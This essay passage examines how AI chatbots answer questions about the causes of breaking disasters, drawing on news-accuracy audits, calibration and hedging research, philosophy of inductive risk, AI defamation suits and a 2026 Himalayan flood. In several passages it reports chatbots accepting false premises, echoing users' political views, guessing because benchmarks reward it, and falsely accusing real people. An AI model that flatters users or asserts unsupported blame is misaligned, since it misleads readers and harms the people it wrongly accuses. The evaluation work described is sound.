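The most detailed results come from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Every day from February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned each service's stories into 25 multiple-choice questions a day, each about a detail such as a figure, a name or a place. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions, typically within a day of publication.

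The four best chatbots scored above 90%, but they were choosing from five options, which is easier than answering without any. That April, the researchers asked one day's questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 87% with them to about 71% without. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o-mini.

Most of the 1,497 errors came from the search for sources. In 39% of them the chatbot found nothing useful, and in another 33% it found a source on the same subject that gave different details. Chatbots that found the right article usually read it correctly. Only 1.5% of errors came from dropping a qualifier, such as reporting something "proposed" as "enacted." Grok seems to have made that mistake about the weather agency's budget. Such mistakes may be especially serious after a disaster, when a qualifier can show that a suspected cause has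 not been established.

Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, against 89% to 91% for the other languages. Chatbots answering in Hindi often relied on English sources, which gave different figures or left out local details. The mix of topics explained part of the gap. The researchers also sent every query from the United States, which may have pushed the search toward English pages. Still, someone asking in Hindi about a flood in one Himalayan valley needs the village-level detail that chatbots were worst at finding.

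In this test, the right answer was whatever the BBC had reported that day. If the researchers had run it on the day of the blackout, a chatbot that repeated the BBC's weather explanation could have gotten full marks.

Other audits give lower scores, partly because they count different things. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a serious problem in 31%, and 20% had invented or outdated details. The EBU was still citing these results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public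 service media* (2026), though the assistants have changed a lot since the audit.

The rankings don't agree either. In *Introducing NewsBench*, which reports the company Forum AI's own benchmark, about 9% of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one factual error, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Suzgun and colleagues ranked Grok near the top and ChatGPT's models at the bottom. The versions tested may have differed, and counting every answer with any error penalizes long answers. If an answer makes 20 factual statements and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 33%. A ranking from one audit is therefore a poor guide to which chatbot to trust after a disaster.

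Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, also tested chatbots on false claims as they spread. It counted 39 major errors by ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini over five months. Grok and ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept saying that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, even after Full Fact had published a correction. The count isn't an error rate, because Full Fact asked about material it had already picked out as misleading. Two of the three Gemini versions, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, were also a generation behind. But misattributed footage is common after disasters, and the Gemini example shows that publishing a correction doesn't always stop a chatbot from repeating an error.

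The same charity later asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many of the answers were reliable and that no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, and some changed from day to day. After a disaster, answers should change when new evidence comes out, so a test of consistency has to separate those changes from random ones.

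### When the question assumes the answer

Suzgun and colleagues tested four of the chatbots on questions with a **false premise**, an untrue assumption built into the question by changing one detail. For example, the BBC had reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan. The figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform, but the altered question credited it to the Heritage Foundation. The chatbots could also choose a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer."

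| Chatbot | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Accuracy, altered questions | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

Newer models have replaced all six, and GPT-5 already had a successor when the test ran. The news-rating company NewsGuard was testing ChatGPT-5.2 that January.

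The drop in accuracy probably overstates how badly the chatbots would do in conversation. A good reply to the Project 2025 question would give the 53% figure and correct the source, but 53% was a wrong answer on the test. The last column is more informative because it counts any explicit correction in the model's reasoning. GPT-5 did badly on both measures, accepting the false premise 64% of the time. Each chatbot answered only 100 altered questions, all in English, and the researchers describe the results as "suggestive probes" of robustness.

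"How did the staffing cuts cause the flood deaths?" also assumes something nobody has shown, that the cuts affected the outcome. An unproven premise is harder to catch than a false one. The altered BBC questions contradicted a published article, so a chatbot could find the error by searching. On the first weekend after a flood, no article contradicts the unproven link, and a search for it mostly returns people asserting it, along with true facts about the cuts. A chatbot can catch the problem only by looking for evidence that supports the premise and finding none.

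This would be harder because the tested chatbots tended to accept the user's version of events and then search for information that fit it, as Suzgun and colleagues found. The same tendency would also cause trouble if someone instead asked why the cuts had made no difference.

Newer results on false claims are more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though the rules were easier on the search engines. A chatbot failed if it left a false premise unchallenged, but a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page were false. However, the test used falsehoods that had already been disproved, which is not true of most early theories about a disaster.

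### Declining to answer

**Abstention** means declining to give an answer, or one part of it, because the evidence doesn't support one. Chatbots used to do this often when people asked about the news. NewsGuard regularly tests them on ten false claims, asking about each in three ways: neutrally, in a way that assumes the claim is true, and in a way meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards, as Euronews (2025) explains. The headline rates combine all three:

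| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025 and attributes the change to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they would once have declined. The explanation is plausible, but the headline exaggerates the decline in quality. Among the questions chatbots answered, the share of false replies rose from 26% to 35%, and they also debunked the claim on a larger share of all questions. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate of false replies at 20%, only a month before it reached 35%. The chatbots are unlikely to have gotten that much worse in a month, so the rate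 probably depends a lot on which claims are tested.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Grok, Claude and Gemini, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. NewsGuard (2025) explained chatbots' poor results in June 2025 by noting that when news is moving fast, false claims spread before anyone has published accurate reporting for a chatbot to find. The same explanation applies directly to disasters.

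NewsGuard's fail rate counts declining to answer as a failure. This makes sense for provably false claims, since the user needs to hear that they are false. It would be the wrong rule for a question like why Air India 171's fuel switches changed position, where the best available answer is that nobody has established why. Training a chatbot to do well on NewsGuard's test could make it worse at answering such questions.

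Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that most tests of AI models encourage guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more credit than a wrong answer. They compared two of the company's models on obscure factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, while answering almost as many correctly (22%, compared with 24%). Developers can therefore train a model to guess much less and still get almost as many answers right, at least on questions with short factual answers. Questions about a disaster's cause also require the chatbot to abstain only in part, by reporting what happened but declining to say why.

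### What a chatbot's "probably" is worth

If a chatbot is going to qualify its claims, its hedges need to mean something. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. They asked a model the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the extra answers contradicted a given sentence from the first:

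confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / extra answers)

They then averaged this over every sentence containing a particular hedge, such as "probably." If a model's "probably" went with about 80% confidence on some questions, it should do the same on others, even if people use the word differently.

Within one set of questions this worked fairly well, with an average error of 11 percentage points for GPT-5. When the researchers applied the meaning of each hedge to a different set, GPT-5's error rose to 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was only 12 points, but its hedges all went with nearly the same confidence. If "possibly" and "probably" mean almost the same thing, their meanings are easy to carry over, but the reader learns very little from them.

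For most of the models, the clearest distinction was between hedged and unhedged sentences. A user can learn something from whether a chatbot hedged, but little from its choice of "likely" over "possibly."

Even a perfectly consistent hedge would only measure how often the model repeats an answer. By this measure, a chatbot asked on the afternoon of the blackout might have been fully confident in the weather explanation, giving it 20 times out of 20 because every search led back to the same withdrawn alert.

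Asking an AI system for a percentage doesn't reliably distinguish an established cause from a guess. A chatbot is **calibrated** if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that the model it studied most closely, a small open one called Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, stated near-certainty whether or not it was right. Measuring how often the model's repeated answers agreed gave a better estimate, with a typical error of about 25 percentage points instead of 78. Larger commercial models may do better when asked directly for their confidence.

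Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model can tell an established cause from a guess. As Matta and colleagues point out, a model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. After a disaster, it would be as confident in a rumor as in a cause that investigators had confirmed. A model can also be calibrated across a whole benchmark while being badly overconfident about one kind of question, and questions about the cause of a recent disaster would be a small part of most benchmarks.

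A chain of claims can't be more probable than any link in it, and the researchers also tested whether the model's confidence followed this rule, which matters for long causal explanations. They gave the model two-step questions, in which it had to find one fact to get to another, and then gave it the second step alone with the first already solved. The second step alone has to be at least as easy as the full question, but in 31% of cases the model's measured confidence was higher on the full question. Some of these cases may be noise, since each estimate came from at most 16 answers, though the reversals were often large. A chatbot with this flaw could be more confident that staffing cuts led to deaths than that they worsened the forecast, even when its argument is that the cuts led to deaths by worsening the forecast.

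### Too much weight on the latest headline

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) bears on whether recent news helps a chatbot judge a developing story. Karkar and Chopra gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 questions from prediction markets, first without any news and then with up to ten snippets published before each question opened. All four models are now out of date.

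On average, the news barely changed accuracy, which went from about 64% to 62%. Accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance questions but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment questions. In one case, a model had correctly predicted, with 85% confidence, that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. After reading headlines that such an increase was "likely," it wrongly predicted that they would. Karkar and Chopra call this error rumor overweighting.

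Predicting an event and explaining one are different tasks, but both require a model to treat "officials suspect" as weaker than "officials found." GPT-5, the newest of the four models, was the only one whose overall accuracy improved when given the news, from 63% to 66%. A gain that small could easily be due to chance, but it's also possible that newer models handle rumors better.

### Judging the cause itself

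Older research tested causal reasoning more directly, with mixed results. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman, a researcher at Microsoft, and his colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two quantities affects the other, such as altitude and temperature, 97% of the time. It also identified necessary and sufficient causes in short stories with 86% accuracy. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested 17 models on problems without real-world content. They told the models only which abstract variables were correlated and asked what caused what. The models did little better than chance.

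These results fit together if the models were relying on general knowledge about the world. That knowledge is useful, but it establishes only what can cause harm. Understaffed offices can make worse forecasts, for example, but concluding that this office did so that night requires different evidence. Jin's result probably understates the ability of today's models to solve abstract puzzles, because they are far better at formal reasoning than those of 2023. The difficulty in the first week of a disaster is different, because a model has to notice that the decisive evidence is missing.

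A model might also change who or what it blames to suit the user. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's stated political views. Those models are long obsolete and the questions weren't about disasters, but the same tendency could affect an answer about a governor's budget. Researchers could test for it by writing one file of evidence about an invented flood, changing only the governor's party and the user's, and checking whether the model's causal claims change.

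Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged political claims with and without summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best setup scored 0.90 with the summaries and 0.27 without them. The researchers concluded that models are now limited mainly by access to the right information, rather than by reasoning. But PolitiFact had already judged the claims in those articles, so the model only had to find the right article and read it. In the first days of a disaster, there is often no such article, or only one about a narrower claim, like the article ChatGPT cited when it answered "no" about Texas.

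### A test on fresh disasters

None of the scores above comes from comparing a chatbot's first answers about a disaster's cause with the findings of the later inquiry. Such a test would be slow but not complicated.

Researchers would first publish a rule for choosing disasters, such as every fatal airline crash and every blackout that affects more than a million people, so that they couldn't favor famous mistakes. They would question each chatbot six hours, one day, one week and one month after the event, several times over, and save the answers along with the version of the model and the pages it cited. Each round would include these questions:

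- **Neutral:** "What caused the crash?"
- **Leading:** "How did the staffing cuts cause the crash?"
- **Leading the other way:** "Why did the staffing cuts have nothing to do with the crash?"
- **Political:** the neutral question, from a user who mentions supporting one party or the other.

A chatbot that was judging the evidence would make the same causal claims in all of them.

Two groups of graders would then score every causal claim. The first would work within days, before knowing the outcome could bias them, and judge whether the published evidence justified the chatbot's confidence in the claim. The second would wait for the final report and mark each factor as a cause, a contributing factor, ruled out or not addressed. The last category matters because investigators often leave out a popular theory without testing it, as the NTSB did with diversity hiring. Both scores are necessary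 because a guess can turn out to be right without good evidence behind it.

When a chatbot gives a probability, the researchers could use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o:

score = (f − o)²

A chatbot's answer can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability it gives and the outcome, which is 1 if the factor contributed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that factors with a certain amount of early evidence turn out to have contributed 30% of the time. A chatbot that says 30% will average 0.21, one that flatly denies the link will average 0.30, and one that flatly asserts it will average 0.70. So the best strategy is to report the real chance. For answers that use words instead of numbers, researchers could ask ordinary readers what probability they took away.

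A chatbot that always said "nobody knows yet" would never make a false accusation, but it would be useless once investigators had established something. The test should therefore record abstention separately from accuracy, as *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) does for questions about British government services. The test should also give credit for passing on findings as they come out, such as the NTSB's early warning about the helicopter route in Washington.

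The number of disasters limits how much researchers could learn. If a chatbot's main explanation were wrong in 9 of 30 disasters, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Asking more questions about the same 30 disasters wouldn't help much, because answers about the same disaster would tend to be right or wrong together. Official findings can also be mistaken or disputed, so researchers would have to leave out inquiries controlled by a suspect, such as Iran's into the airliner its military shot down.

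Final reports take a year or more, and by then the companies will have replaced the models. A second, faster test could use the factual reports that the NTSB's staff publish before the board decides on the probable cause. Researchers could give a model only those reports and ask it which factors contributed, how confident it is in each, and what further evidence would settle the question. The model would have all the evidence, so a wrong answer would reflect poor judgment rather than a failed search. The researchers would have to use accidents whose final reports came out after the model's training ended, and turn off its web access, so that it could neither have learned the answer in training nor look it up.

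## What a false accusation costs and what silence costs

Even a chatbot that judged evidence perfectly would have to decide how probable a causal claim must be before asserting it. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about that threshold, because they weigh the harm of a false accusation against the harm of silence differently.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a chatbot gives a causal claim a probability p of being true, and can only assert the claim or leave it out. A is the cost of asserting it when it is false, and S is the cost of leaving it out when it is true:

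| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Assert it | 0 | A |
| Leave it out | S | 0 |

The expected cost of asserting the claim is (1 − p)A, and the expected cost of silence is pS. Asserting is better when

(1 − p)A < pS, which rearranges to p > A/(A + S)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a reputation.

If falsely saying that a particular dispatcher caused deaths in a flood by missing a call does nine times as much harm as leaving out the claim when it's true, a chatbot should be at least 90% sure before saying it, since 9/(9 + 1) is 0.9. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies about the same threshold, 10/11. Blaming the dispatcher is harder to justify than saying the missed call contributed to the deaths, because missing it must also have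 been wrong. If the chatbot is 95% sure that the missed call contributed, and 90% sure that missing it was wrong if it did, the chance of both is about 86%, which is below either threshold.

A claim that warming worsened a heatwave accuses no one in particular, and leaving it out could make a city slower to prepare for the next heatwave. If silence does twice as much harm as a false claim, the threshold for making the claim is a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or one third. The harm values in both examples are invented. By the same formula, the Australian investigators' 66% standard is appropriate if a false finding does about twice as much harm as a missed one.

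With a threshold of one third, the formula implies that a chatbot should assert a claim it considers 40% likely, even though the claim is more likely false than true. People accept a smoke alarm that is wrong more often than right, but a chatbot that stated such a claim flatly would misrepresent its own confidence. It therefore needs a way to raise the possibility without asserting it.

A denial has its own threshold too, because a false "no" can end an inquiry that would have found something.

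### The argument that nobody can avoid the value judgment

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't leave it to other people to weigh the harm a mistake could do. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and no evidence completely proves one, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one **inductive risk**.

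Emergency rooms admit many people who aren't having heart attacks so that they miss very few who are, while criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict few who are innocent. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas shows that scientists already face this choice between errors when they record their data. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting doubtful slides as healthy rather than cancerous makes dioxin look safer. Officials in Maine weakened water-quality standards after an industry-sponsored review of the slides.

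A chatbot makes similar choices before it mentions a cause, such as whether to count a post that opened during a hiring freeze as a vacancy "due to the cuts", or whether to say that a fuel switch "moved" or "transitioned". Douglas doesn't treat values as evidence, though. Caring about budget cuts can be a reason to look harder for their effects, but it doesn't make them more likely to have caused a death.

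### Reporting the probability instead

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted that the consequences matter but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagines a scientist who has tested a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet to a monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can serve both. Jeffrey proposes that the scientist report how probable it is that the batch is safe, and that the doctor and the vet each decide what to do.

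This applies even more to a chatbot than to a scientist, because a chatbot rarely knows what a user will do with its answer. Suppose a dam has burst and two people ask whether a design flaw was to blame. One lives below a dam of the same design, and the other is about to publish the engineer's name. A 40% chance of a design flaw is more than enough reason for the first person to go and stay with relatives, but far too little for the second to publish the name.

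Rudner had anticipated this reply. He pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 40%, which takes another judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't "accept" hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that the difficulties with his view might be fatal to it. Douglas sides with Rudner and adds that, in practice, researchers can't always say exactly how uncertain their results are. Some rely on death certificates, for instance, which are sometimes wrong, and for rare diseases nobody knows how often. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that advisers can't avoid such judgments, whatever form their advice takes.

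Rudner and Douglas are right that hedging doesn't remove the judgment, but it does make the judgment matter less. A chatbot that says 35% when the evidence supports 45% makes a much smaller mistake than one that says "yes" when the answer is no. For most causal claims, reporting a probability or a range is therefore better than a yes or no, if the number comes from evidence. For many claims in the first week, nobody has such a number, and a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute.

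The reply fails when users forget the probability and remember the name, and Daniel Wegner's headline experiments suggest that many will. In the dispatcher's case, A is 9 and S is 1. If a hedged statement is half as useful as a plain one when the claim is true, whether to hedge depends on how much harm the hedged statement does when the claim is false. If users take the hedge seriously, so that the harm is only 0.5, hedging is the best choice for any probability from 50% to about 94%. If most of them remember only the name, so that the harm is 8, hedging is never the best choice. The chatbot should then leave the dispatcher out when the probability is below 90% and accuse the dispatcher plainly when it is above 90%.

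Jeffrey recognized that some choices are all or nothing. Someone who is 80% sure that the ice on a lake will hold must still either walk on it or stay off. Similarly, an AI system either names a person or doesn't, however sure it is. Writing "the dispatcher on duty" usually avoids identifying anyone, but in a small town with one dispatcher, the job title identifies the person as well as a name would.

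### Who has to prove what about the weather

Climate scientists had a similar argument in 2011. Attribution studies had usually started from the null hypothesis that humans had played no part, and kept that assumption unless the data contradicted it. In *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability*, Trenberth (2011) proposed reversing this. Trenberth argued that because scientists already knew humans were warming the planet, the burden of proof should fall on anyone claiming that a particular change in climate had no human component. Trenberth thought too many researchers were making Type II errors, or false negatives, by failing to report real effects.

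An invented example shows what depends on the choice. Suppose that warming worsened 80 of 100 floods and did nothing to the other 20. The records are short, so the usual test detects only 30% of the real effects. It also reports an effect in 5% of the floods that warming didn't worsen. The reversed test assumes an effect of a stated size unless the data contradict it. Suppose it wrongly clears warming in 5% of the floods that warming worsened, and correctly clears it in 30% of the others:

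| | Usual test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects reported | 24 | 76 |
| Real effects missed | 56 | 4 |
| False effects reported | 1 | 14 |
| Total cost if a missed effect is twice as bad as a false one | 113 | 22 |
| Total cost if a false effect is nine times as bad as a missed one | 65 | 130 |

Both columns use the same data. Which test is better depends on how much harm a false accusation does compared with silence. It also depends on how many of the floods warming worsened, assumed here to be 80. If warming had worsened only 10, scientists using the reversed test would wrongly conclude that it had worsened 63 others.

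Myles Allen, who had asked in 2003 whether scientists could attribute a single flood to emissions, opposed the change. *In defense of the traditional null hypothesis* (Allen, 2011) called it misguided because human influence has made some weather events more likely and others less likely, so assuming a human effect doesn't settle which of the two happened. *Nullifying the climate null hypothesis* (2011), by Judith Curry, another climate scientist, examined how people use the null hypothesis in science and political argument. Allen thought Curry's alternative, to abandon such tests as useless, was even worse.

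Another objection is that both tests answer the wrong question. People want to know how probable it is that warming worsened a flood, but a test measures how surprising the data would be if it hadn't. The julesandjames blog post *null hypothesis in climate science* (2011) makes this criticism from a Bayesian standpoint, in which scientists start with a probability based on what they already know and revise it as data come in. Trenberth's paper also mentions that approach, and says that estimating the size of the human contribution would be more useful than testing whether there is one. World Weather Attribution now mostly tries to estimate that size.

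In Assam, the records were too poor to show an effect of climate change or rule one out. The reversed test would have treated the missing data as grounds for blaming climate change, and officials responsible for the drains and embankments would have welcomed that. A claim that blames no person can therefore do more harm than it seems to, because it can excuse particular people.

In 2018 the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined why many attribution scientists had reacted angrily to the storyline approach, which those scientists thought lowered standards. Lloyd and Oreskes argued that neither the storyline approach nor the probabilistic approach is right or wrong in every context, because society may worry more about overestimating harm in one case and about underestimating it in another. An engineer choosing the height of a flood wall might reasonably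 prefer to risk a false positive, while a court deciding whether an oil company must pay damages might not. A chatbot serves both kinds of user, so it should give the estimate and explain which error the method is more likely to produce.

### What false accusations have cost

Defamation suits are the best record of the harm done by false statements from AI systems. None of the following suits is about a disaster, and most of the details are allegations that no court has tested.

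Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, lost customers after AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, linked it to a case brought by the state attorney general. There was no such case, and the company couldn't get the error fixed with Google's own tools, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). The company's complaint against Google alleges that one customer canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained the summary was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reports that Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the lawsuit back to Minnesota's state courts because Google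 had missed the deadline for moving it, but didn't rule on whether Google was liable.

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Google over 22 statements from its AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault. Google doesn't argue that the statements were true. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). At this stage the court has to accept his allegations, so the ruling only lets him try to prove them. Because both sides treat him as a public figure for now, he has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says he warned the company's legal department twice beforehand. Meta settled an earlier suit of his in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot (The Verge, *Google is fighting the defamation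 battle Meta caved on*, 2025). At that point no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

Google argues that its tools carry warnings about accuracy, but Adams left that argument for later. A similar argument helped OpenAI win a Georgia case in 2025, after evidence showed that the person who read the false statement had seen the warnings and that a reasonable reader wouldn't have believed it. But Wolf River's canceled contract suggests that a general warning can protect the company without protecting the person accused.

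The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google after an AI-generated summary falsely described him as a sex offender and a concert was canceled (OECD, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, 2026). A Munich court found that Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams, but Google disputes the ruling (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

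*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes what it counts as the eighth and ninth AI libel suits in American courts. Both allege that AI summaries of real documents overstated the accusations in them. These suits are the most relevant to disasters, because a chatbot would make the same mistake if it reported investigators' list of risk factors as a list of causes.

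The risk of a lawsuit is a poor measure of who a false accusation hurts. American governments can't sue for libel. Companies can afford to sue, but a mechanic or a dispatcher usually can't. A developer who considered only the risk of a lawsuit would therefore take more care to avoid falsely accusing companies than workers, even though workers need the protection more.

People who are wrongly blamed, and their families, can also face harassment. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users misidentified a missing student as a suspect, and his family received abusive messages while they were still searching for him. After the midair collision over Washington, social media users named a transgender National Guard pilot as the helicopter's pilot. She hadn't been on board, and she posted a video to prove that she was alive.

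Even an accusation with some truth in it can be dangerous. In 2002 two planes collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing 71 people, while a single air traffic controller was handling the area. In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash stabbed the controller to death. The final report, published three months later, found that the controller had noticed the danger too late, but also that managers had tolerated leaving one person in charge at night.

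### What silence has cost

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Regulators soon knew that a faulty sensor could make the plane's software push its nose down. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond but let the plane keep flying, although it estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Anyone who waited for Indonesia's final report on the first crash before connecting it to the software would have waited until October 2019, seven months after the second crash.

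In April 2014, state-appointed managers switched Flint, Michigan, to river water to save money, and the switch exposed residents to lead. In September 2015 the pediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha announced that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood had roughly doubled since then. State officials disputed her figures at first but soon accepted them, and the city went back to its old supply in mid-October. Her peer-reviewed paper didn't come out until December, and waiting for it would have meant about two more months of contaminated water.

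Both examples favor speaking early, but people remember them because the suspicion was right. Nobody keeps a list of the times when someone held back a wrong accusation. Hanna-Attisha also had blood tests, which are much stronger evidence than a chatbot usually has in the first week, and she was blaming a decision about water rather than one engineer.

The harm done by silence, S, also depends on who is silent. If a regulator says nothing about a dangerous plane, people keep flying on it. A chatbot can't ground planes, and its users can usually read the news, so S is smaller for a chatbot and its threshold for making the same claim should usually be higher. The exception is a warning users can act on themselves, such as not to drink the water.

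### When one answer reaches millions

AI systems produce billions of statements a day, and a single written answer increasingly replaces a list of links, as Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) notes. A larger audience increases both the harm from a false accusation (A) and the harm from silence (S), so audience size alone doesn't mean a chatbot with millions of users should be more cautious than a columnist. If both harms grow a millionfold, A/(A + S) stays the same.

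A larger audience raises the confidence an AI system needs before naming a culprit only if it increases the harm from a false answer faster than the harm from silence. For accusations against individuals, it probably does. Suppose that one reader in 100,000 would threaten a person they believed had killed children. The chance that at least one reader would do so is about 1% among 1,000 readers and over 99.99% among a million. Relying on one system also makes errors harder to correct. If a thousand writers each had a 10% chance of blaming the wrong person, about 900 would usually get it right and could correct the others. If everyone relies on one system with the same 10% chance of error, there is a 10% chance that they all get the false answer.

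Repetition can also make a guess look like evidence. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to about 43%. Four independent reports would raise it to about 95%, which is above even the threshold for naming the dispatcher. But if one chatbot's guess led to a blog post, a news story and a widely shared comment, all four count as one report, and the chance is still 43% at most. Another chatbot that found all four in a search could count them separately, as people did with the weather explanation for the Iberian blackout. A chatbot should trace a causal claim to whoever first made it, and give no extra weight to text that merely repeats an AI system's answer.

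Starbuck's suit relies on a chatbot's answers as evidence. His estimate that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him came from Google's AI, as did the claim that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that he said routinely made things up. Adams allowed both allegations for now because at this stage they only have to be possible. Outside a courtroom, a chatbot's account of its own audience or design deserves very little weight unless company records confirm it.

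The record so far on correcting AI systems' false accusations is discouraging, even though a developer can fix an answer for everyone at once, which should make it easier to correct than a rumor. The Munich publishers' cease-and-desist letter didn't get the false statements corrected, according to ASIS International. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews falsely said he was serving a life sentence and kept making false claims about him long after he complained. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the claims in his amended complaint run from May 2025 to late September 2026. After a disaster, a false accusation that lasted 16 months could persist through most of the investigation.

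## The Himalayan floods of August 2026, from the first hours to the second week

On the morning of August 26, 2026, a flood of water, ice and mud ran down the valleys on the border between Nepal and China. Three weeks later the two countries had counted 1,446 dead and at least 6,669 missing, according to Muser Press' *'No doubt' of climate change role in deadly China-Nepal flood* (2026). The leading explanation changed twice within three days, so even a chatbot that answered well on the first day would have had to correct its answer by the third.

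### The first day

At 8:37 a.m. local time, part of Langtang Lirung, a mountain just inside Nepal, fell into the valley below. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which tracks earthquakes worldwide, first reported a magnitude 4.4 earthquake. Crellin (2026), in *Deadly flash flood wipes away villages in Nepal, Tibet*, reported that Nepal's foreign minister blamed an earthquake for the avalanche that led to the floods. Later that day the USGS corrected its report, saying that a glacial collapse and debris flow had shaken the ground about as hard as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake. The collapse had therefore caused the shaking that was first blamed for it.

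Before the correction, a chatbot could have said that instruments had recorded shaking near the border and that officials suspected an earthquake. It had no basis for saying that an earthquake was the cause, because Nepal has earthquakes of that size every year and they don't normally make mountainsides collapse.

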